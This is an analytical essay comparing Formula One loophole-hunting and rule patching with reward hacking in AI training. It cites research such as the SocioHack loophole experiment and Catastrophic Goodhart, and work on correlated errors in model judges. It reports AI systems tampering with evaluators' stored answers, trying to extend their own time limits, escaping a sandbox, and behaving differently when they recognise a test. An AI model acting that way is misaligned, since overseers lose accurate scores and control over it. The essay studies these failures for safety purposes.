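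Aversa and Guillotin suggest that teams were more likely to switch to new technology when the rules were tighter. Looser rules made it less clear which technology would win, so teams tended to stay with what they had. Tighter rules also favored, in the long term, teams that upgraded the core and peripheral parts of the car together, while looser rules favored those that upgraded them in sequence.

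According to Aversa and Guillotin, an earlier study of Formula One by Marino, Aversa and colleagues (2015) found that firms did best with moderate experimentation when the rules changed radically. Radical rule changes are therefore hard on the teams too, since the boldest response can lose them races.

Neither study counts loopholes, so we can't use them to estimate how often a new rule opens one. Aversa and Guillotin note that firms usually find ways to work both within and around regulations. If tighter rules push teams toward unfamiliar technology, as the Le Mans cases suggest, a patch may also lead them to technology with which the rule-maker has less experience. The compression-ratio patch itself opened an apparently harmless gap for cold engines, which Coch pointed out.

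### A patch after every loophole

Nobody can rerun a Formula One season with faster rule-making to see whether it helps, but researchers can do something close to that with AI models and simulated rules. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment behind SocioHack, the collection of 72 simulated rule environments mentioned earlier.

Thirty-two of the environments reproduce real regulations with known loopholes, in areas such as insider trading, bankruptcy and drug patents. The researchers removed the amendments that had closed those loopholes and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 environments contain loopholes the researchers planted, and the last 20 retell those in invented worlds.

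One environment concerns airline tickets. A traveler earns points for saving money and arriving safely, and the airline can punish breaches of its contract. A known loophole is to buy a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and get off where the flight connects. Each round of training went like this:

1. The model read the rules, the scoring and all patches so far, then wrote several strategies in plain language. Nothing in its instructions asked for loopholes.
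2. A second model translated each strategy into actions from a fixed list, which the first model could not see, and worked out the consequences and the score.
3. A strategy that broke an existing patch earned nothing. Any other strategy earned half a point, or a full point if it beat the best score so far, plus up to one more point for its rank within the group.
4. Training made the model more likely to write strategies like the ones that had earned most.
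5. Each successful loophole became a written patch, which the researchers' system added to the rules for the next round.

This is much faster than any rule revision in racing. To match it, the FIA would have to rewrite its regulations after every race, without holding votes or considering money already spent.

The model still rediscovered an average of 61.25% of the historical loopholes across the 32 real regulations. In the airline environment, a single strategy touched on nine of the ten problems that the real amendments addressed. The strategy was for the traveler to skip flights, take only carry-on luggage (since checked bags go on to the final city) and not link frequent-flyer accounts to such bookings. Four other models, trained the same way, rediscovered between 46% and 52% of the historical loopholes.

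Training helped less than these figures suggest. The same model without this training, given the same number of attempts and no patches, found 53.75%. In the invented worlds, the untrained model found 60.60% of the planted loopholes, and the trained model found 52.10%. The historical loopholes were also public knowledge, so the model may have remembered some of them from its original training data, though memory can't easily explain the results in the invented worlds.

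The drug-patent run shows how much faster rules can be revised in training than in law. American law lets a patent dispute delay a cheaper copy of a drug, and companies found ways to stack these delays. The earliest patches matched a reform that Congress passed in 2003. The next ones matched limits that the Supreme Court set in 2013 on paying a competitor to stay out of the market, and later ones resembled bills that Congress had still not passed in 2026. One training run therefore covered more than a decade of legal fixes, enacted and proposed, in roughly historical order. Liu and colleagues call this order a tendency, not a guarantee, and the model's earlier training data may again have included the history.

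Most runs lasted ten rounds, but the researchers extended five of them to 100.

| Rules | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Round with the best score | Strategies passing in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

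The patches did some good. In four of the five environments, the scores from loopholes peaked early and then declined, and by the last round hardly any strategy passed. This gives the reassuring argument some support. But the number of loopholes kept growing through the 100 rounds, and in the drug-patent and credit-card environments, the model kept the same underlying trick and reworded it to fit the patches.

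Liu and colleagues attribute this to the patches, many of which addressed the visible scoring terms but not the mechanism. The FIA did better in its dispute when it banned any component that "functions to increase" the compression ratio. An FIA inspector can also examine a part no matter what the team calls it, whereas the strategies in SocioHack are only text. A more skillful rule-writer might therefore have stopped more of the strategies, but faster patching would hardly have helped, since every patch arrived before the next round.

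Changing the penalties had little effect either. The researchers multiplied the penalties in the scoring by values from zero to 20. Heavier penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but the share of historical loopholes found stayed about the same.

They also tried changing the training itself in three of the environments, where the model found 70% of the loopholes on average without any defense. Making the model's output less random worked best, lowering that to 57%, apparently because the model explored less. The other methods, such as holding the model close to its original behavior, left the figure between 63% and 73%.

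When the researchers asked the model to criticize its own strategies, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes. It caught loopholes with obvious legal or ethical problems more often than those that relied on an ambiguous procedure.

Patching a set of rules also doesn't remove the skill a model gained from searching them for loopholes, and that skill can carry over to other rules. A model trained only on the real regulations later found more loopholes in the planted environments than models trained directly on those environments, by more than 15 percentage points at its best.

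A language model simulated these institutions and also did the judging, though human reviewers agreed with the judge on 93 of 100 sampled matches. The researchers used open-weight models, which anyone can download, and did not test the leading closed ones. They also did not try human review of the rules or monitoring after release. Their results are evidence of a mechanism, but they don't show how much damage real institutions would suffer.

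### Two illustrations with invented numbers

Two short calculations show when repair keeps up. The numbers in both are made up.

The first uses a standard result from the study of queues. If people find *r* loopholes per unit of time and each stays open for an average time *T*, the average number open at any moment is

*N* = *r* × *T*.

Suppose racing teams find four serious loopholes a year and the FIA takes six months to close each one. Then, on average, 4 × 0.5 = 2 are open at a time. Now suppose an AI system finds ten a day and its developer closes each in 14 days, far faster than the FIA. Then 10 × 14 = 140 are open at a time. To keep the average at two, the developer would have to close each loophole in a fifth of a day, or just under five hours.

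The formula holds only if the developer can fix loopholes as fast as they arrive. If ten arrive each day and the staff can fix only eight, the backlog keeps growing by two a day. The formula also gives equal weight to trivial and serious loopholes, although 140 open loopholes could matter less than two. In SocioHack's long runs, for instance, the later loopholes were usually worth less.

The second calculation concerns patches that open new gaps. Suppose each patch opens *b* new loopholes on average, each of which needs a patch of its own. One original loophole then leads to

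1 + *b* + *b*² + *b*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *b*)

loopholes in all, as long as *b* is below 1. If every second patch opens a new gap, *b* is 0.5 and the total is two. At 0.9 the total is ten, and at 0.99 it is 100. Once *b* reaches 1, the sum has no finite value, because each repair makes at least as much work as it removes.

The two effects multiply. With *b* at 0.5, the four loopholes a year in racing become eight, and the number open at a time rises from two to four. With *b* at 0.9, the developer's ten a day become 100, and 1,400 are open at a time.

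Nobody has measured *b* for Formula One or for AI. The SocioHack counts aren't enough to estimate it, because a loophole found after a patch may have existed before it. But the formula does show why careless patches create so much work. Reducing *b* from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the total work by a factor of five, whereas patching faster leaves the total unchanged and only shortens the time each loophole stays open.

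### When updating a proxy works

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) also offers a theoretical case for repeated revision. It considers a person who cares about several things and a machine whose proxy includes only some of them. Because everything draws on limited resources, the machine can eventually improve the things in its proxy only by taking resources from the things left out.

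The example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only the first two. The value to the designers is the sum of all four quantities, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100.

In our own illustration of the result, the two measured quantities start at 1 each, the two unmeasured ones start at 7 each, and none can fall below zero.

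| Each measured quantity | Each unmeasured quantity | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy is a good guide, and the true value rises from 16 to 20. Then the true value falls, ending below 16, while the proxy score keeps improving. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a much stronger result, that any fixed proxy of this kind eventually makes the person worse off, with no limit to the loss. They assume that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and that some unmeasured quantity can fall low enough.

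They then let the person step in at regular intervals and either keep the proxy, replace it or switch the machine off. The person should always choose the quantities that currently matter most for the resources they use. In the example, those are the two measured ones until all four reach 5, which is when the person should stop the machine. Revision of this kind guarantees improvement, but only under several conditions:

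- The person sees the current state of the world and knows which quantities matter most in it.
- The machine is efficient, meaning that it reduces an unmeasured quantity only when this helps to raise a measured one. A machine that destroys things for a negligible gain could do unlimited harm before the first check, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once.
- The machine changes the world slowly compared with the time between checks.
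- The machine does not interfere with the person's ability to change the proxy.

The third condition most directly addresses whether rules can be revised fast enough without a racing season. If the machine can change the world at a speed of at most *ε*, and *δ* is the time between checks, the world can change by at most *ε* × *δ* between checks. That change has to be small enough that the proxy is still a good guide.

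Suppose each measured quantity in the example rises by one unit a day. A person who checks daily sees all four quantities reach 5 on the fourth day and stops with a true value of 20. A person who checks weekly finds on the seventh day that the value has already fallen to 14.1. If the machine were seven times as fast, the person who checks daily would also find a value of 14.1 at the first check. So an AI developer has to check more often as the system gets faster, but doesn't need a racing season to do so.

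Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a machine that leaves every unmeasured quantity unchanged. Combining this with regular revision would lead to the best possible state, but they acknowledge that both are hard to achieve in practice.

### Who controls the clock

An obvious objection is that AI developers can pause training while they fix the rules, but the FIA can't pause a season. The FIA publishes its calendar before the year begins, and the races go ahead whether or not it has finished repairing the rules. A developer can stop training at any time, spend a month on a patch and start again. The FIA also can't replay a season, whereas a developer can discard a model that has learned to cheat and return to an earlier saved copy.

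This is a good answer for training. The 140 open loopholes in the first illustration may waste only computing time if the system is sealed off from the world and the developer fixes them before release. In the theoretical model, the option to switch the machine off removes the guarantee of eventual loss.

But a developer will stop only if it notices that something is wrong. The test environment also has to stay sealed. In the UK cybersecurity test described earlier, the model got out of its intended scope and affected real organizations. Extra time doesn't improve a patch unless the developer uses it well. SocioHack effectively paused after every round, and the model still found ways to reword an old trick so that it kept working.

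After release, how quickly a developer can fix a model depends on how people get it. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can change it for everyone at once, which is faster than any racing team can rebuild a car. The developer can also switch it off, but has a reason to hesitate because customers who rely on the model will lose their service. If people have downloaded the model, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, so copies with the old fault may run for years.

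The other conditions also get harder to meet. A developer can watch a training run continuously, but it may never see what a customer's copy does with the customer's own data and tools. A model in use can also finish a task and cause harm long before the next review. In racing, by contrast, rivals watch the same cars at the same track and complain within days.

Liu and colleagues raise a further problem with models that keep learning after release. Developers increasingly train new versions on the results of real use. If a model earns a good result through a loophole in an insurance contract or a tax rule, and nobody recognizes the loophole, the next round of training will reward the model for using it. Training and use then happen at the same time, so the developer can no longer finish fixing loopholes before they affect the outside world.

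## Does a more capable optimizer change the kind of loophole?

A developer who has to fix loopholes while a model is in use would prefer them to stay the same kind from one model to the next. Racing loopholes mostly do stay the same kind. The double diffuser and the Mercedes engine came 17 years apart, and in both cases rivals complained about a part that met the wording of a limit but defeated its purpose. A stronger AI system may find loopholes in the scoring, which no racing team can reach.

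### Goals and constraints

Racing teams find their loopholes in the rules that limit the car, because the official timing measures their goal almost exactly. The FIA's aims, such as close racing, are much harder to measure, but the FIA awards no points for them, so a team can't win a title by faking them.

In AI training, the score is usually itself a proxy, so any mistake in it is a mistake in the goal the optimizer pursues. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their builders, and distinguishes flawed scores from flawed environments. StarCraft II, a computer war game, produced both. When researchers rewarded AI players for damaging enemy units, the players let the enemy's shields regrow so they could damage them again, which called for a different score. In experiments without this reward, the players learned to run out of the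 area where they had control, because the game's built-in AI then took over their units and fought rather well. Fixing this would require changing the area's boundary rather than the score.

A car also has limits that need little enforcement. It must obey physics, and an inspector can measure whether it fits the prescribed dimensions. Inside a computer, the only limits are those somebody has programmed, and the scoring may be stored in a file the optimizer can change.

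Google DeepMind built FunSearch to look for new mathematics. A language model writes programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the search builds on the best. FunSearch led to the largest improvement in 20 years on one version of the cap set problem, a long-studied puzzle about points on a grid. But Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch also found where the computer's memory held the correct answer that the evaluator used for comparison, and altered that memory to make the answer easier to match.

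The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI and two universities, proposes machine learning experiments, runs them and writes papers about the results. Its developers limited each run to two hours. When one experiment took too long, the system tried to raise the limit to four hours instead of making its code faster. The equivalent for a racing team would be slowing down the official clock, which it can't do by improving its car.

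Intelligence does not seem to explain this, since Novikov describes the language models in FunSearch as very simple. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, never tampered with its score. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) explains that AlphaGo's world consisted of the board and did not include the code that decided whether it had won. FunSearch, by contrast, wrote programs that ran on the same machine as the evaluator, so even a modest optimizer could get at the answer.

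Access therefore matters at least as much as ability, though a more capable system can use limited access to gain much more. Russell imagines a far more intelligent AlphaGo that infers that the computer and the people outside it exist, then persuades those people to change its reward. A *Slate Star Codex* review of Russell's book describes a robot that is rewarded when its owner thanks it for completing a task. A weak robot may have no better option than doing the chores, but a stronger one could hold the owner at gunpoint and demand endless thanks.

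Optimizers can find loopholes in physical machines too. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a controller for the hot plasma in a fusion reactor. According to Dharna and colleagues, it kept the plasma stable for two seconds by using magnetic coils meant for a different purpose, which put a lot of strain on the machine. The engineers were impressed but asked the researchers never to do it again. The researchers retrained the controller without access to those coils, and it managed without them. This patch worked because the controller had no other way to use those coils. An agent that can write and run its own code usually has more than one way to do something.

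### Choosing by a noisy score

Not every error in a score leads to trouble. Suppose a developer can choose among many candidates, such as possible answers or possible models, and sees only a score for each:

score = true value + error.

Suppose the true value and the error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because they have the same distribution, each accounts for half of any given score on average, so a candidate that scores *s* has an expected true value of *s*/2.

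The best of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the best of 1,000 candidates scores about 4.6 on average and has a true value of about 2.3.

| Candidates | Average best score | Its average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

The developer who believes the score will be disappointed, and more so after a longer search, but the longer search still finds a better candidate. Even if the error's standard deviation is three times that of the true value, so that only a tenth of a high score is real, the best of 1,000 candidates is worth about 1.0, compared with 0 for a random pick. The essay *Constructing Goodhart*, which discusses Goodhart's law (the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target), also concludes that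 unrelated noise of roughly constant size is no reason to stop optimizing.

This changes when enormous errors are not so rare. In a normal distribution, extreme values become rare very quickly. In a heavy-tailed distribution, they become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, as with financial returns, where a single day can outweigh years. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that selecting for high scores can then gain nothing at all. Write *V* for the true value and *X* for the error. Their theorem on selection has these conditions:

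- *V* and *X* are independent, and *V* has a finite average.
- *X* is subexponential, which means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them almost always accounts for it. Formally, P(*X*₁ + *X*₂ > *x*) / P(*X* > *x*) approaches 2 as *x* grows.
- Extreme true values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors. For some *p* above 1, *t*ᵖ × P(*V* > *t*) / P(*X* > *t*) approaches 0 as *t* grows.

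Then, as the minimum score *t* rises, the expected true value *V* of the candidates that reach it approaches the average over all candidates. A very high score can come from an outstanding candidate or a very large error, and the error becomes overwhelmingly more likely as *t* rises.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. The true value is standard normal, as before. In the first case, the error is also standard normal. In the second, the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number *x* with probability 1/*x*².

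| Minimum score | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.10 |

A more demanding optimizer gets better results when the errors are normally distributed, although a score of 20 would practically never occur. If the errors are heavy-tailed, being more demanding makes the results worse, until they are no better than a random choice.

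They don't end up below average, however, unless the proxy conflicts with something else people want. *Constructing Goodhart* gives the example of a factory that managers judge by the number of nails it makes. Smaller molds produce more nails, but eventually the nails are useless. If the factory is already so well run that it can't improve one thing without sacrificing another, it can only make more nails by making them smaller or weaker. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe this mechanism in their work on updating proxies. Racing cars are full of such trade-offs too, but lap time gives each the right weight, so an engineer who goes too far in one direction soon sees slower laps.

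Kwa and colleagues also checked whether the errors in real scores look heavy-tailed. They used two openly available reward models, which learn from human ratings to score answers, to score 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 texts from a chatbot. Most of the results looked roughly normally distributed, and one was ambiguous. A targeted search for high-scoring text found only small gains.

This is somewhat reassuring for chatbots that learn from such scores, but it applies less well to agents that can access their own tests. If a program alters the stored answer, a worthless solution can get the top score, so the error is as large as the scale allows. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents the catastrophe in their theorem, but a bound doesn't help much if a program can get the top score as easily by cheating as by honest work.

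They also concede that independence seems to fail in practice. In one of their examples, only mediocre options have any error, so the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre options, even though the errors are not heavy-tailed. A developer therefore needs to know where the errors occur as well as how large they are on average.

### Russell's loophole principle

One response to a faulty score is to keep it and forbid the bad ways of raising it. Russell doubts that this can work against a sufficiently intelligent machine. The logician Moshe Vardi suggested telling a robot to fetch the coffee without disabling its off-switch. Russell answers that the robot could obey and still keep people from the switch, by surrounding it with a moat full of piranhas or zapping anyone who came near it.

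Russell's "loophole principle" says that if a sufficiently intelligent machine has an incentive to bring something about, people generally can't write prohibitions that stop it from doing that or something equivalent. The main evidence is tax law, which people have been trying to write without loopholes for thousands of years.

Russell also argues that human laws work as well as they do because people tend to leave loopholes alone. They either understand the moral principles behind the law or aren't clever enough to find the loopholes. A machine that was clever enough and didn't care about the principles would force societies to pass hundreds of new laws a day. Holding its owner liable wouldn't solve this, since a machine loyal to an unscrupulous owner would avoid detection.

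The argument is convincing for broad prohibitions on a machine that can act in many ways and still has the forbidden result as its goal. It is less convincing for narrow prohibitions. Nobody, however intelligent, can win at tic-tac-toe against correct play, because the game is small enough to work out completely. Formula One's fixed cylinder width also leaves little room for interpretation. "Do not harm the user's interests" is much broader, and much of what people want from AI systems is closer to that.

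Russell's own remedy is to remove the incentive: the machine should be uncertain about what people want and treat their commands as evidence. In the *Book Review*'s example, a robot ordered to make paperclips starts to make them from its owner's dog, and the owner lunges to switch it off. The robot concludes that it has misunderstood and lets the owner do so. Russell admits that a machine that rules out someone's true preferences at the start may become certain of false ones. He knew of no working machine that avoided this by allowing for an unlimited range of preferences.

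Another reply keeps the written rules. Russell's principle concerns rules by "mere humans", but rule-makers can use AI too. Before a rule takes effect, they could use a model to search the draft for gaps, fix what it finds, and repeat the search, in private and for as long as they like. They can also forbid everything they haven't expressly allowed, and they may have access to stronger models than the people they regulate. The FIA's 15 or 20 rule specialists are outnumbered by the engineers of even one team, but a developer with enough computing power could put more effort into checking a rule than any optimizer will put into attacking it. SocioHack, the experiment with simulated rules, gives this idea some support. A legislature with the same model could have found about three-fifths of the historical loopholes in advance, if the model's memory of them didn't inflate that figure.

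Finding most loopholes is much easier than finding all of them. Suppose a set of rules has 100 serious loopholes and a checker has a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The checker will miss five on average, and the chance that it finds all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

Those five may do no harm for a while, because an optimizer with the same abilities as the checker will probably overlook much the same things. The danger comes from an optimizer that is stronger or makes many more attempts. Rule-makers would therefore have to repeat the search with each new generation of models, preferably before anyone else does.

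A checker can also be wrong. Rainbow Teaming, another case from Dharna and colleagues, is an automatic search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, so that developers can fix the weakness. A second model scored how unsafe each answer was. The search found some prompts that worked, but its collection filled with strange ones that led the second model to classify safe answers as unsafe. The researchers got better results from a judge that compared answers with one another.

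Similarly, in a project that generated programming puzzles, the language model that wrote the puzzles added comments claiming that they required advanced skills, and the model that sorted the puzzles relied on those comments. The researchers solved this by showing the sorting model only the code.

So AI-assisted rule-making brings in a new proxy, the checker's verdict, which someone also has to protect. This is manageable where people can easily confirm a reported loophole, for instance by running a program and seeing whether it gets full marks for a wrong answer. It is harder where the only test is another model's assessment of whether a strategy defeats the purpose of a law. The reply does weaken Russell's principle, since rule-makers are no longer limited to their own ingenuity, but the resulting rules hold only until a better search finds a way around them, which is roughly the FIA's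 situation now.

### Do newer models exploit more?

Results from older experiments were mixed. In 2024, researchers trained an agent to play NetHack, a dungeon game, with rewards based on a language model's judgments of progress. One task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. The scoring code recorded a success 40% of the time, which was unprecedented, but the agent usually hadn't left the first level. It had killed and eaten a yellow mold, which made its character hallucinate. Nearby monsters then changed their appearance at random, and the code counted a success when one of them looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had never found this trick. The researchers suspected that their algorithm found it because it explored better.

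Greater skill can reveal a shortcut, but it can also make the shortcut less attractive, as a 2022 Minecraft experiment suggests. OpenAI trained an agent on videos of people playing, then rewarded it for obtaining certain items. The agent found a glitch that made an item appear in its inventory, which earned the reward without crafting anything. A version that specialized in the first few minutes of human play did not get stuck exploiting the glitch. The researchers thought this was because it already knew how to make real tools, which give access to much larger rewards later on.

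Claude Opus 4.6 and o3 cheated on METR's tests, which made the pessimistic view look stronger. But o3 cheated far more often on some tasks than on others, so cheating rates from different tests can't show whether a newer model exploits loopholes more often than an older one.

Capability kept rising in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, on many evaluations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes further gains in coding and reasoning in November.

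The reports of misbehavior don't show such a clear trend. They cover separate incidents and use different measures, so they establish neither a rise nor a fall in exploitation. Anthropic investigated Mythos 5 after the UK cybersecurity test. An outside partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw it exploit a weakness in its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated as low in severity. Anthropic's own monitoring found no overtly malicious actions, but Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic still assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

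Even a comparison on a single test could mislead, because fewer observed exploits may not mean fewer exploits. The observed rate is the actual rate multiplied by the share that testers detect, and a more capable model may choose methods that they don't recognize. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model cheats in 20% of runs and testers catch every case, while a newer one cheats in 30% and they catch a third. The observed rate falls from 20% to 10%, although the actual rate has risen by half. Tests also cover only the kinds of exploit that testers have thought of, and a developer who has trained a model to avoid those may not have addressed others. A model that recognizes a test may also behave well only during tests. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's reviewers found that this recognition shaped a choice in 43%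 of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

Still, the evidence doesn't support a simple rule that stronger models exploit more. That rule would make conduct depend on ability alone, and the Minecraft agents don't fit it well. The results of Kutasov and colleagues don't either. They greatly reduced one model's blackmail and sabotage in invented dilemmas by changing its training, though neither behavior is reward hacking.

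To exploit a loophole, a model has to find it and then use it. Greater capability helps a model find loopholes, but training can change how often it uses them. In racing the two steps are hard to separate, because a team that discovers a legal advantage will almost always take it, and the FIA can't retrain the designers. An AI developer can try to make a model more capable and also less inclined to exploit loopholes, but can confirm that this worked only for the loopholes it knows how to test.

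## What changes when the optimizers are copies and not rival teams?

The FIA doesn't have to find every loophole itself, because whenever one team finds one, the other ten are trying to work out what it is. On its own, the FIA would be far outnumbered, with 15 or 20 rule specialists against 200 or 300 performance engineers at each of 11 teams, or roughly 110 to 220 engineers per specialist. According to PlanetF1, Tombazis said much the same is true of the engine manufacturers, so the real ratio is higher.

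Formula One engineers work for rival teams. When one team finds a trick, its 200 or 300 people have a reason to protect it, and the 2,000 to 3,000 at the other teams have a reason to expose it. Only one team can win the constructors' title, and a tenth of a second per lap gives no advantage once every car has it. Most of the rival engineers are busy with their own cars, but they know what to look for. So on any single trick, the larger group is usually on the FIA's side, whatever its members think of the rule.

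### How a team exposes a rival

The easiest method is to ask the FIA whether some "theoretical" system would be legal. Teams that suspect a rival typically do this, according to *FIA responds to Red Bull's fuel-flow clarification request*. By October 2019, Ferrari had been fastest in all five qualifying sessions since the summer break, and Autosport's *Legality of Ferrari's F1 engine under scrutiny as rivals chase FIA* put the team's supposed engine advantage at up to 0.8 seconds at some tracks. On 22 October, Red Bull asked about filtering the signal from the fuel-flow meter, which measures how fast fuel reaches the engine, without having to accuse Ferrari of anything. The FIA answered that such filtering would be illegal and sent the answer to every team.

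A team that asks the FIA about a rival's trick gains either way. If the FIA says no, the rival has to give up the trick, and if it says yes, the team can build its own. Asking about its own idea is riskier because, as Hughes explains in *Why the technical battleground was white-hot in Austin*, the FIA tells only that team when it accepts an idea but tells all the teams when it refuses one.

The method still worked in 2026. Mercedes had added extensions to its diffuser as part of an upgrade, and Ferrari asked the FIA about them, according to RacingNews365's *FIA issue technical clarification following request from Ferrari*. Maher reports in *Key Mercedes W17 change as FIA takes action over Ferrari query* that the FIA issued a technical directive against such designs before the Austrian race, which led Mercedes to change its car. A team that ignores such a directive can expect a rival to protest.

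The FIA's 2026 provisions offer several ways to raise a suspicion.

| Route | Article | Who can use it | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | A9.5 | A team or engine manufacturer | No fee in the article |
| Protest | A7.6 | A team | €20,000 deposit |
| Formal report | A6.1.2 | A team or engine manufacturer | €10,000 fee and €40,000 deposit |
| Confidential hotline | A6.2 | Any individual | No fee in the article |

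The deposit for a protest has risen from €2,000 to €20,000. PlanetF1's *FIA enforces increased €20,000 protest fee* says the increase followed calls for higher fees from the Mercedes driver George Russell and McLaren's chief executive, Zak Brown, which suggests that people in the sport thought there were too many protests. A formal report must name the rival and the article it allegedly broke, and include evidence. The FIA returns the deposit if it brings a charge or decides not to investigate, but keeps it if it investigates and brings no charge. Top teams have had budgets of more than $400 million, so these sums will hardly deter a team with a serious complaint.

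The hotline lets employees report their own team. A team may not stop current or former employees from telling the FIA about possible violations, and Article A7.14 lets the FIA grant partial or total immunity to anyone who helps uncover one. In return, that person must tell the whole truth and cooperate until the case is over. An engineer who helped build an illegal part may therefore avoid some or all of the punishment by reporting it.

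Most of these routes work only if a team has broken a rule, and a team using a good loophole hasn't. Rivals can still vote to change the rule, as they did over the compression ratio.

### When rivals join in

Rival teams help protect the rules only while they gain more from exposing a trick than from copying it. When the FIA found nothing wrong with the flexible front wings of McLaren and Mercedes, a reporter asked Christian Horner, who ran Red Bull, whether his team would have to pursue the idea too. Horner answered that "if it's acceptable then you have to join in", according to Gulf Weekly. Each team that joins in has less reason to report the trick to the FIA.

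Teams have always copied one another. Gerard-Reimer (2021), in *Race Cartels*, explains that patents are little use in Formula One because an international application takes at least 18 months to publish, by which time the technology is probably obsolete. Teams rely on secrecy instead, and trade secret law allows competitors to work out a design from photographs. Those competitors still have to understand the part, fit it to a different car, and make and test it, which can take weeks or months, and the rivals who haven't caught up keep complaining in the meantime.

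Sometimes a rival polices the copying. In 2020, Renault protested against Racing Point's brake ducts, a part each team had to design itself. Renault believed Racing Point had received drawings and parts from another team, according to *‘It’s about the future of F1’*. Racing Point replied that it had more than 800 drawings of its own design process and that copying had been part of the sport for decades. Speedcafe's *Ferrari seeks Racing Point rule clarification* notes that rivals conceded the point about copying.

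Gerard-Reimer is more worried about teams that stop competing. The rules let a team buy some parts from a rival, including the engine and gearbox, and some small teams have partnered with large ones. In 2026, there were only five engine manufacturers for 11 teams, so several teams raced with a rival's engine. A customer that benefits from a trick in its supplier's engine has little reason to report it.

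### Weaknesses shared from the start

A company that trains an AI model can run thousands of copies of it at once. The copies have the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts to determine how the model responds. They can still behave differently because their tasks differ and the model picks its words partly at random. But if training has left the model inclined to exploit a certain kind of scoring error, every copy has that inclination from the start and doesn't need to get it by reverse engineering another copy's work.

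Suppose each of 100 systems has a 1% chance of exploiting a certain loophole. If the systems are independent, one of them exploits it on average, and the chance that more than five do is about one in 2,000. If they are copies that always act alike, the average is still one, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 exploit it, which leaves no honest system to report it.

Copies also lack a racing team's motive to expose one another, since a copy that finishes its own task loses nothing when another copy cheats. Training can make copies compete, as SocioHack did by ranking strategies against each other. But one model produced all of those strategies, so there was no separate competitor with a reason to object when a strategy lost.

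Using a different model as the checker helps to some extent. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 models, mostly small or older ones, write programs for 224 problems, then let five programs at a time vote on the answer. Voting raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain.

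Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. Errors were more similar among models from the same company and among more accurate models.

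This matters most when models judge other models' work. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far the errors of such judges go together, on a scale where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the judges always err on the same items. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much statistical information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

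independent judges. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, the correlation was 0.56. The last two rows of the table apply the same formula to larger groups and to perfect copies.

| Judges | Error correlation | Worth how many independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Ten from five small open models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Three leading models | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Any number, as alike as those three | 0.56 | At most 1.8 |
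| Any number of perfect copies | 1 | 1 |

The three leading models were right 91 to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference, since their leading models were about as correlated as models from the same company. Pairing a leading model with a small open one gave a much lower correlation of 0.07. But the small models are wrong more often, and adding five of them to six leading models did not beat a simple vote among the original three.

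Newer models show the same pattern. *FinGREAT* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were equally accurate on 483 passages of financial text and shared 27 of the 43 errors that either made. Each therefore made 35 errors, and if those had fallen at random, the two models would have shared only two or three.

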